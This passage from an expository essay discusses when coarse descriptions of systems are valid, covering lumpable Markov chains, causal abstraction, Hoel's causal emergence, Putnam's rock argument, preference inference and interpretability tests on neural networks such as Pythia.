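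The converse is false. A counterexample is a third chain with rows (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Whenever this chain enters or stays in M, it is equally likely to be in state 2 or state 3. The table compares the three chains, each starting from state 1.

| Chain | Chance of returning from state 2 | From state 3 | After one step in M | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
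| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Row 3 altered | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| M split evenly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the evenly split chain, someone with only the coarse record can't predict better by remembering more of it, so the coarse description is computationally closed. It is not informationally closed, because someone who knew the fine state could put the chance of an immediate return at 0.4 or 0 instead of 0.2. The accuracy of the coarse prediction also depends on how the chain got into M. If an experimenter puts the chain into state 3, the chance of an immediate return is 0, not 0.2.

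Mathematicians call a chain like this weakly lumpable because merging its states works only for some starting conditions. They call the original chain strongly lumpable. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), Kemeny and Snell's condition guarantees that the coarse process is Markov for every starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues show that the distinction also applies to causal states in general. Strong lumpability of the causal states gives informational and causal closure, while weak lumpability guarantees only computational closure.

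One example is a model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, the left chamber loses one with probability 0.75q and gains one with probability 0.25q, whichever 30 they are. Someone who wants to predict or control the number of molecules in each chamber therefore needs to know only the current numbers. Simulating these numbers exactly takes 41 states instead of the 2⁴⁰ needed to track every molecule.

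A system can have several closed levels, one inside another. In another of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a walker moves at random on a network with two communities of 10 nodes and three communities of 20. Links are strong within communities and weak between them. An analyst can predict which community the walker will be in next from its present community alone, and the size of its next community from the size of its present one alone.

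Closure does not ensure that a description is worth having. Random noise that is independent from one moment to the next is informationally closed, because nobody can predict it from any history. A quantity that never changes is also closed. Rosas and colleagues compare two cellular automata, rings of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change by a fixed rule. In the first, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The parity of the whole ring (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) then never changes, so it stores one bit about the past. In the second, the rule counts only the cell and one neighbour, which makes the parity even after every step, whatever the start. The ε-machines distinguish these cases, since the parity has two causal states in the first ring and one in the second.

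The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure with the example of a programmer, who controls a computer by changing its code without needing to follow individual electrons. Rosas and colleagues add that their condition guarantees this kind of control only if the fine description includes everything relevant. If the fine description leaves out a common cause of two variables, a coarse description can predict one from the other perfectly even though setting one would not change the other.

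### Setting a total

Researchers once thought that total cholesterol in the blood determined the risk of heart disease, and they tested this by giving patients different diets. Some experiments found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflict to a faulty coarse-graining. The total includes both low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which they describe as harmful and protective respectively, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

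Suppose that risk is LDL minus HDL. If total cholesterol is 200, the risk is 100 when LDL is 150 and HDL is 50, but 0 when both are 100. The effect of setting the total to 200 therefore depends on the LDL and HDL levels used to reach it, so "set the total to 200" does not describe a single intervention.

Total cholesterol may still predict risk well if nobody intervenes. In a population where everyone's HDL is 50, risk is always the total minus 100. If a new diet then raised a patient's HDL from 50 to 100 and left LDL at 150, the total would rise from 200 to 250. The formula would predict that the risk had risen to 150, but the actual risk would have fallen to 50.

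*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, in a similar case, no arrow between total cholesterol and heart disease, in either direction, gives the right effects for interventions on both. More data on total cholesterol would not help, because the correlation is real and the problem is the choice of variable.

An analyst can repair the description by stating which component absorbs the change. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) does this by releasing one component from its usual equation and keeping the others in place. If someone raises the total from 200 to 220 while HDL stays at 50, LDL becomes 170 and the risk is 120. If LDL stays at 150 instead, HDL becomes 70 and the risk is 80. Each instruction now has one effect. The analyst could instead record the difference between LDL and HDL. This is just as coarse, since it also replaces two numbers with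 one, but people with the same difference have the same risk.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a general test. The fine description must be a causal model, in which an equation determines each variable's value from other variables and outside influences. To intervene on a variable, an analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value.

The analyst also needs a mapping τ from fine states to coarse states and a mapping ω from fine interventions to coarse ones. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine model if, for every permitted fine intervention i,

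τ(P_fine under i) = P_coarse under ω(i),

where P stands for the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The left-hand side comes from intervening in the fine model and then coarsening the result. The right-hand side comes from coarsening the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that someone could actually perform it. If one fine intervention extends another, by setting further variables as well, the corresponding coarse interventions must be related in the same way.

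Total cholesterol fails this test because the fine interventions "LDL 150, HDL 50" and "LDL 100, HDL 100" both become "total 200". The coarse model can make only one prediction where the fine model makes two different ones.

A total can also be a legitimate cause, depending on which effects the analyst records. For example, if two radiators heat two rooms, each kilowatt from a radiator might warm its own room by 2 degrees and the other room by 1. With 4 kilowatts from one radiator, the rooms warm by 8 and 4 degrees. With 2 kilowatts from each, both warm by 6. The average is 6 degrees either way, so an engineer who records total power and average warming has a correct causal model. The model would be incorrect if the engineer instead recorded the warming of one room, because the same 4 kilowatts can warm that room by 8, 6 or 4 degrees, depending on which radiators supply them.

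### How strict the match should be

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformation is too permissive a definition. If two models each have only one possible starting condition and allow no interventions, each is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes the weather and the other an election. The analyst can simply map every state of one model to the only outcome of the other.

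Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every starting condition. They also derive ω from τ, because an analyst free to choose ω separately could pick one that hides real differences. A fine intervention corresponds to a coarse one only if τ maps the fine states it leaves possible to exactly the states that the coarse intervention leaves possible.

Their election example shows what this rule excludes. Two advertisements influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. The fine model records each vote, and the coarse model records the number of yes votes in each group and who won. Running an advertisement is an intervention in both models, and so is fixing all 33 votes in a group. But forcing one voter to vote yes leaves that group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. No intervention in the coarse model restricts the total to exactly that range, so the coarse model cannot predict what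 happens if somebody bribes a single voter.

A different difficulty arises when the fine model describes an object by its mass, speed and height, and the coarse model by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass to 2 kilograms leaves every combination of energies possible, because the speed and height could still have any values. By the rule, this intervention corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. But if the object had a mass of 1 kilogram, was 1 metre up and was moving at 1 metre per second, doubling its mass at the same speed and height raises its kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule and its potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. Beckers and Halpern restore the match by permitting only interventions that set the mass, speed and height together. The analyst therefore has to state the permitted interventions as well as the variables.

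In a strong abstraction, the coarse model has to support every intervention on its own variables. In a constructive abstraction, each coarse variable also has to come from a separate cluster of fine variables, as each group's total does in the election. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive if they meet a few minor technical conditions, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

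Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one group of its neurons carries the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves the group's activity, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the saved activity swapped in. If the explanation is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6, and similar swaps should work for other inputs. A correlation between the group's activity and the sum would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because later layers might not use that activity. The test is easier to pass when there are fewer limits on how the researcher may map neurons to variables.

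Coarse models rarely match real systems exactly, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the definitions to models that are nearly right. If one of the radiators warmed its own room by 1.9 degrees per kilowatt instead of 2, a total of 4 kilowatts would warm the rooms by 5.8 to 6 degrees on average, depending on how much each radiator supplied. A coarse model that always predicted 5.9 would be wrong by at most 0.1, which is good enough for most engineers. The error for cholesterol is much larger, because a total of 200 is compatible with any risk from −200 to 200.

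### Can a coarse description carry more causal information?

A coarse description that passes these tests loses nothing relevant. In *When the map is better than the territory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2016) argues that it can also gain something. He measures causation with "effective information". If an experimenter sets the system to each of its states with equal probability, effective information is the mutual information between the state they set and the state that follows.

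Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. For someone who knows which state the experimenter set, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it was one of the first three and zero if it was the fourth, or about 1.19 bits on average. Effective information is the difference between 2 bits and this average, about 0.81 bits.

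Merging the first three states into one gives a coarse system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. Setting the system to each state half the time gives 1 bit of effective information, 0.19 bits more than the fine description has. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

Merging removes the noise among the first three states, but the same gain can occur without noise. If all three led to the first state with certainty, the figures would again be 0.81 and 1, because different causes would have the same effect. Hoel compares coarse-graining to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line so that each arrives reliably. A line's capacity is the most information it can carry over all ways of choosing the inputs. The four-state system's capacity is 1 bit, and on Hoel's account only the coarse model reaches it.

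The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others have objected that the gain comes from the weights on the interventions. In the fine calculation, the experimenter picks one of the first three states three-quarters of the time. In the coarse one, the experimenter picks the merged state half the time, which is the same as giving each of the three states a weight of 1/6 and the fourth a weight of 1/2. If both calculations use the same weights, the gain disappears.

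| Total weight on the first three states | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

More generally, if the weights match, coarse-graining can discard mutual information but cannot create any. An experimenter can get the full bit from the fine description by setting the fourth state half the time.

Equal weights also make the fine-level score depend on how many states the analyst distinguishes. If seven states mix evenly instead of three, effective information at the fine level drops to 0.54 bits, and with 99 it drops to 0.08, while the coarse description stays at 1 bit. Hoel presents this as causal emergence that grows with the size of the system. But an analyst could get the same figures from a single system by splitting its mixing states into more states that behave identically, which would not change what anyone could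 do with the system.

Eberhardt and Lee object in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables can be highly ambiguous, as in the cholesterol example. Hoel defines a coarse intervention as an average over the corresponding fine ones, and his 2016 account allows merging states that behave differently. For the chain with row 3 altered, "set the system to M" would mean setting it to states 2 and 3 equally often, which gives a 0.25 chance of returning to state 1. Using only state 2 would give 0.4, and using only state 3 would give 0.1. The objection does not apply to the four-state example, because its three merged states behave identically.

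### Hoel's replies and the 2025 revision

In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel dismissed Aaronson's criticism as a misunderstanding. He argues for equal weights because a causal analysis should depend on what each state does, not on how often it occurs, just as a randomised trial assigns treatments without regard to who would have chosen them. This is a good reason not to use observed frequencies, but randomisation does not determine which treatments count as separate. A trial that assigns equal numbers of patients to a placebo and to each of three colours of the same pill gives the drug to three-quarters of them, while a trial that ignores colour gives it to half.

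He also suggested that nature may act on a system with regular frequencies, in which case the weights need not come from an experimenter. That could justify the coarse calculation for a system whose surroundings put it in the fourth state half the time. But the same frequencies would apply to the fine description, which would then also have 1 bit.

Comolatti and Hoel tried other measures of causation in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). Many of these measures were higher at the coarse level, whether the authors weighted states equally, by observed frequency or by closeness to the actual state. The exception was average effective information weighted by observed frequency, which showed no gain, as Aaronson had said.

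Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, no longer uses effective information as the test for emergence. The new theory starts from sufficiency, which is how probable an effect is given its cause, and necessity, which is how improbable the effect would be without that cause. Hoel illustrates necessity with a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions and speeds of the air molecules were not, because many other arrangements would have produced it.

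Hoel scores a whole system by adding its determinism and specificity, then subtracting 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. Both range from 0 to 1. In the four-state system with equal weights, determinism is 0.41 and specificity is 1, so the fine description scores 0.41, compared with 1 for the coarse description.

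The revision also attributes part of the score to intermediate levels. Merging two of the three mixing states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Hoel would therefore attribute 0.41 to the fine level, 0.17 to the intermediate level and 0.42 to the coarsest. He calls a system more complex when such gains are spread over many levels. The result depends on which sequence of coarse-grainings the analyst follows, and Hoel acknowledges that the theory does not yet combine the different sequences. But it does exclude coarse descriptions whose behaviour is inconsistent with the fine description, which should remove the worst of the ambiguities that Eberhardt and Lee identified.

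Hoel argues that the new score no longer needs equal weights to detect emergence, and the example supports him. If the fine description uses the coarse weights, 1/6 for each of the first three states and 1/2 for the fourth, it scores 0.5, still well below the coarse description's 1. But the gain now comes entirely from dividing by a term that grows with the number of states. The score, which is determinism plus specificity minus 1, equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Both descriptions carry 1 bit, which is divided by 2 for the four fine states and by 1 for the two coarse ones. An analyst who splits the mixing states more finely will again lower the fine score without changing the system.

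Hoel has a principled answer, since each of the three mixing states is a poor predictor of the exact next state whatever weights are chosen. The score identifies descriptions whose distinctions all make a difference. I don't think it shows that the coarse level has causal power that the fine level lacks, because anyone with the fine description can calculate every effect of every coarse intervention.

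Hoel also distinguishes his question from the one that lumpability answers, which is whether states can be merged into a valid coarse description. If eight states each lead only to themselves, merging them into two groups of four is valid. But the fine and coarse descriptions both score 1, so Hoel counts no emergence. In the four-state system, merging is valid and also improves the description on his measure. An engineer who only wants to keep that system out of its fourth state would do equally well with either description, but the coarse one has fewer states to monitor.

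## Telling an informative description from an empty one

The tests for a coarse description all start from a mapping between fine states and coarse ones. If an analyst can choose any mapping, almost any description can be made to fit almost any object, so we learn nothing about the object from the fit. Philosophers first worked out this problem for computers, and it has since come up in attempts to infer what an agent wants and to explain how a neural network solves a task.

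### A rock that follows a thermostat's rule

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with finitely many states and a rule for which state comes next. The heated room's settled cycle, in which 20 degrees is always followed by 19 and 19 by 20, is about the simplest example. Putnam's own example also alternates between two states, A and B.

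Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
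| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State the automaton requires | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

An analyst can define a as "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "in s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has followed the automaton's sequence. If A is 20 degrees and B is 19, the rock has also followed the heated room's cycle for seven minutes. To match any other sequence, the analyst only has to group the states differently.

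Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right functional organisation, which many functionalists take to be computational. If a rock has every such organisation, then either rocks have minds or functionalism is wrong. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar, and that computation therefore depends on an observer and is not intrinsic to physics.

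### Transitions that would have happened

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts that the rock never repeats an exact state but denies that it realises the automaton. On his account, a system realises an automaton only if state A is followed by state B however the system reached A. This requirement resembles Ashby's test for an absolute system.

The rock fails this requirement in two ways. Suppose someone picks it up at 12:03 and warms it in their hand. The sets s₁ to s₇ contain only the exact states from one undisturbed run, so the warmed rock's state is probably in none of them, and a is no longer followed by b. To work out each later state from an earlier one, as Putnam argued an all-knowing mathematician could, the mathematician would also need to know everything that reaches the rock in the meantime.

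The second failure is that Putnam's mapping leaves out states the run never reaches. If the heated room were at 17 degrees, it would warm to 18, and this is true even if the room never gets that cold. Nothing in the rock's seven minutes corresponds to 17 degrees, so nothing about the rock makes that transition correct. Putnam matched one trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through, but not the rule that produces the trace.

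Searle's wall has the same defect. Even if somebody paired the wall's states with WordStar's during one session, the wall would almost certainly not have entered the right state if the session had gone differently.

Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, so he does not rely on the objection that a set like "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is unnatural. He also shows that correct counterfactuals, meaning correct transitions in cases that did not occur, are not enough by themselves. For example, if the rock contains a clock that ticks reliably and a dial that stays wherever someone puts it, an analyst can assign a temperature to each combination of dial position and tick.

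| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Dial at 2 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Dial at 3 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |

Whatever the dial and the clock read, the next tick puts the rock in a state whose assigned temperature is the one the room's rule requires. The rock now realises the whole rule for temperatures from 17 to 21, as long as the clock never runs out of ticks. Chalmers proves that a clock and a dial are enough to realise any finite automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since from any state they follow a single path that ends in a cycle.

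### Inputs and parts

When a description includes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states. If the weather is an input, 20 degrees is followed by 19 on a mild night and by 17 on a very cold one. A clock ticks the same way whatever the weather, so it no longer fits the description.

Chalmers then gets round this too by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a complete recording would. The analyst can take each recorded sequence, work out what the automaton would have done, and label the recording with the result. Any system with a dial, an input memory and the right outputs therefore realises every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. For example, such a system that always outputs 0 would realise a program that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive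 but accepts that it follows from the definition.

His remedy is to require states with parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, the rule gives each component's next value, and each component has to correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The heated room has two components, temperature and switch. If someone tapes the switch down when the room is at 20 degrees, the next reading has to be 21. Nobody can do the same with the labelled clock and dial, because no region of the rock holds the switch's position separately from the temperature.

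An analyst could still cheat by storing the whole previous state in every part. With three parts, the system would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, which is impossible for any realistic object.

This reply rules out the rock and the wall, but the impossibly large system still meets the definition, and Chalmers thinks it should not. He suggests requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition but does not work out what "uniform" means. The rule about separate regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place while it runs.

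Some descriptions also remain easy to satisfy. Every object realises the automaton with one state, and many objects realise several automata at once. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to realise different complex automata at the same time. If the right computation is sufficient for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts something similar for a computer that runs two sophisticated programs. The problem in these cases is that too many descriptions are true of the same system. Each description is still informative, because it would be false of most objects.

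Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system realises the trace of an automaton. Chalmers's objections do not refute this version. Whether it matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what a machine will do next needs the rule, because the trace covers only what has already happened. A philosopher might still hold that a person's present experience depends only on what is happening in the brain now, not on what would have happened otherwise. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, notes that no precise, shared definition of realisation exists.

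### Goals that fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. If every outcome scores 0, every policy totals 0, so every policy is optimal. The thermostat is then optimal, and so is one with crossed wires that heats a hot room. "It maximises its reward" is true of both, so it can't help us predict what either will do.

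Ng and Russell responded by preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour clearly beats the alternatives. That helps if the agent chooses well. People often choose badly, so anyone inferring their preferences must also specify how those preferences lead to actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observing behaviour is not enough to separate people's preferences from the way they act on them, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not help.

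The thermostat is enough to show the difficulty. Here are three accounts of it:

- It prefers temperatures close to 20 degrees and always makes the best choice.
- It prefers temperatures far from 20 degrees and always makes the worst choice.
- It has no preferences and switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise.

All three accounts fit what the thermostat does at every temperature, including those nobody has recorded, so we cannot choose between them by checking their counterfactuals. (At exactly 20 degrees, both settings lead to a temperature one degree away, so either setting counts as both best and worst.) The first two accounts would still agree if the thermostat had new options, such as opening a window, because the worst choice by a reversed standard is the best choice by the original one.

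Simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between them either. The second account differs from the first only by two reversals, which add a few words to the description however complicated the agent is. The third account may be the shortest, since it consists of the rule alone, so an analyst who always chose the shortest account could conclude that no agent wants anything.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to help, because a helper who believed the first account would keep the person's room near 20 degrees, while one who believed the second would let it freeze. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, because observing behaviour cannot supply them. Most people make such assumptions without noticing, for example when they take a wince as a sign of pain.

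### Maps that fit any network

Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network follows a simpler algorithm. They swap activity between inputs, as in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, and measure how often the network then gives the output that the algorithm requires. This proportion is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers first rewrite a layer's activity as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables, using a reversible function called an alignment map.

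Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as sentences and digital images can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
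- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The second assumption has much the same effect as Chalmers's input memory. If every input produces its own pattern of activity, the pattern serves as a record of the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then calculate the algorithm's variable from that record and send the result of each swap to a pattern that gives the required output. In that case the map carries out the algorithm, and the network does little more than store the input.

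Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens with maps that a computer can learn. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received four short lists of numbers and had to say whether the questions "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer. They compared three kinds of map. The simplest picked out individual neurons. A linear map could also rotate the axes along which it measured a layer's activity. A non-linear map was itself a neural network, up to ten layers deep.

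With linear maps, an algorithm that first computes both equalities fitted the early layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map reached a fit of over 80% even on a network with random, untrained weights.

For one algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples could reproduce those examples more than 99% of the time, but with 1,280,000 examples it did not get above 55%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it is of practical size or that training will find it.

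In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that one. One network learned to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are equality tests, and another learned the equivalent form "Q and (P or R)". The researchers then tested both forms as descriptions of each network. With linear maps, the form a network had learned scored almost perfectly in the second layer, while the other form scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, both forms scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the test no longer showed which form a network had learned.

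Sutter and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Ann and Ben met at the station, and Ben gave the ticket to", the right answer is "Ann". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout, including before training. The fit of linear maps followed the model's real progress much more closely.

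These sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. When the researchers tested the maps on names absent from that data, they could not find a fit for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This result is the most useful one for anyone who wants to keep using the method, because it distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that has not, without requiring the map to be linear.

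### Many explanations of one small network

Strict limits on the map do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every part.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR without error when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit allowed 535.8 such readings on average, for a total of about 45,500. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including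 some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

XOR is an easy test because an explanation has to match only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but not beyond that. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its final layers. But those layers were about as small as the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about large networks as a whole.

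Having many explanations is a milder problem than the one raised by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, where every algorithm fits and a fit therefore conveys nothing. When thousands of explanations fit but many others fail, each fit still rules something out. Some of the 85 circuits may also be genuine spare routes through the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network, and they compare this to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which predict the same motions. A researcher who claims that the network uses one algorithm rather than another still needs more evidence than a perfect score.

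### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to restrict the mapping, as Chalmers does with separate regions and as researchers do when they allow only linear maps. The restriction is easy to apply, but it is an assumption about the object. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, so a restriction that suits one feature may hide another. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. Researchers had the same problem earlier with probes, and did not resolve it. Probes are small programs that learn to read a variable from a network's activity.

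Testing on unseen cases requires no theory of how the object stores information, but the cases must be new in the right way. Tests on new sentences exposed the untrained language models only when the names were also new.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes more generally that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item. Dennett illustrates this with a row of black squares printed in dots, with different amounts of random error. Listing 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. If a tenth of them are wrong, listing the errors takes about 420 bits and stating the pattern takes a few more, so the pattern is real despite the noise. If half of them are wrong, using the pattern saves nothing. Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data if one prefers a simple description with many errors and the other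 a complicated one with few.

By Dennett's standard, the description of the rock is empty because "the rock is in state A" can't shorten a record of the rock's temperature, position or vibrations, whereas the heated room's rule and a starting temperature can replace a thousand readings of the room. For a neural network, the length of the alignment map has to count towards the total length of the description. Otherwise, a long map could contain all the detail that a short algorithm leaves out.

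The table compares how the remedies treat four doubtful descriptions.

| Remedy | Putnam's rock | Clock and dial | Thermostat that makes the worst choice | Untrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counterfactuals | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts, for familiar names |
| Restricted mapping | rejects | rejects, if states need parts | accepts | rejects, if maps must be linear |
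| Unseen cases | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects, for new names |
| Compression | rejects | rejects | accepts | not tested |

None of the remedies rules out the perverse account of the thermostat, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary account and is almost as short. The remedies otherwise complement one another, which is a reason to use several.

### A checklist

Suppose a researcher claims that the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model identifies who receives the ticket by tracking whether the giver was named first or second.

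1. **What result would count against the claim?** The researcher can swap in the activity from a sentence with the other order of names. If the model's answer does not switch to the other person, the claim is wrong.
2. **Does the method also succeed where it should fail?** With non-linear maps and familiar names it does, since it fits the untrained model perfectly. That score is therefore no evidence for the claim.
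3. **Does the mapping work on cases it could not have memorised?** With new names, it works for the trained model and fails for the untrained one. This is good evidence that training made the difference.
4. **How much of the work does the mapping do?** A linear map does reasonably well on the trained model even with new names, so most of the fit does not depend on a complicated map.
5. **Which rival descriptions pass the same tests?** Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on this task, and Méloux and colleagues' results make it likely that others would fit too. The researcher can say that the model carries information about the order of the names and that changing this information changes its answer, but not yet that this is the only algorithm that fits.

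## Deciding whether the described system is an agent

Some goal fits any behaviour, so a useful test of agency must require more than that. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such tests, but an analyst can apply each one only after making some other choice, such as the observables, the boundary, or the interventions to which the system could respond.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

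Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system of states and transitions that meets three conditions. It is interactive if it can respond to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state. A system has states and rules only at a level of abstraction, so the analyst has to specify the level first. If the observables are the temperature and the switch, the thermostat on its own is interactive but not autonomous, because its switch moves only when the temperature changes. It is also not adaptable, because its rule is always "on below 20, off otherwise".

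A rock is not interactive for someone who watches it with the naked eye from ten metres away for ten seconds. With better instruments and more time, the same person would find that the rock absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night and slowly erodes, so it is interactive at that level of abstraction.

Floridi and Sanders' classification of a pendulum depends on the level of abstraction. If the level leaves out gravity and air resistance, the pendulum seems to swing by itself, so it is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. They hold that it becomes adaptable once the level includes air resistance, and interactive once the level also includes the whistling sound it makes. It then meets all three conditions and counts as an agent by this test.

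It is doubtful that air resistance makes a pendulum adaptable. Air slows the pendulum, but a fixed rule for calculating its next angle and velocity can account for that. Denser air does change the rule, but only in the way that turning on a heater changes how a room behaves. If this counts as adapting, almost anything with an input is adaptable. To exclude the pendulum, the adaptability condition would have to require that the system's own experience changes its rule.

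Their third example is the learning program that looks adaptable to its users but not to someone who reads its code. At the users' level, the program meets even this stricter condition and is also interactive and autonomous, so it is an agent at that level.

In 1961, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a machine that shows why reading the code changes whether we judge a system to be an agent. The machine learns noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the possible moves, and an operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random. The operator removes the drawn beads after a loss, but after a win puts each one back with three more of the same colour.

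Suppose a box holds two beads for each of three moves, so that each move has a 33% chance. A loss removes one bead for the move the machine made, lowering that move's chance to 20% (one bead in five), while a win would instead add three, raising it to 56% (five in nine). An observer who records only the moves and results would say that the rule for choosing a move has changed. If the observer also counts the beads, the rule is still "draw at random, then adjust the beads", and only the machine's state has changed.

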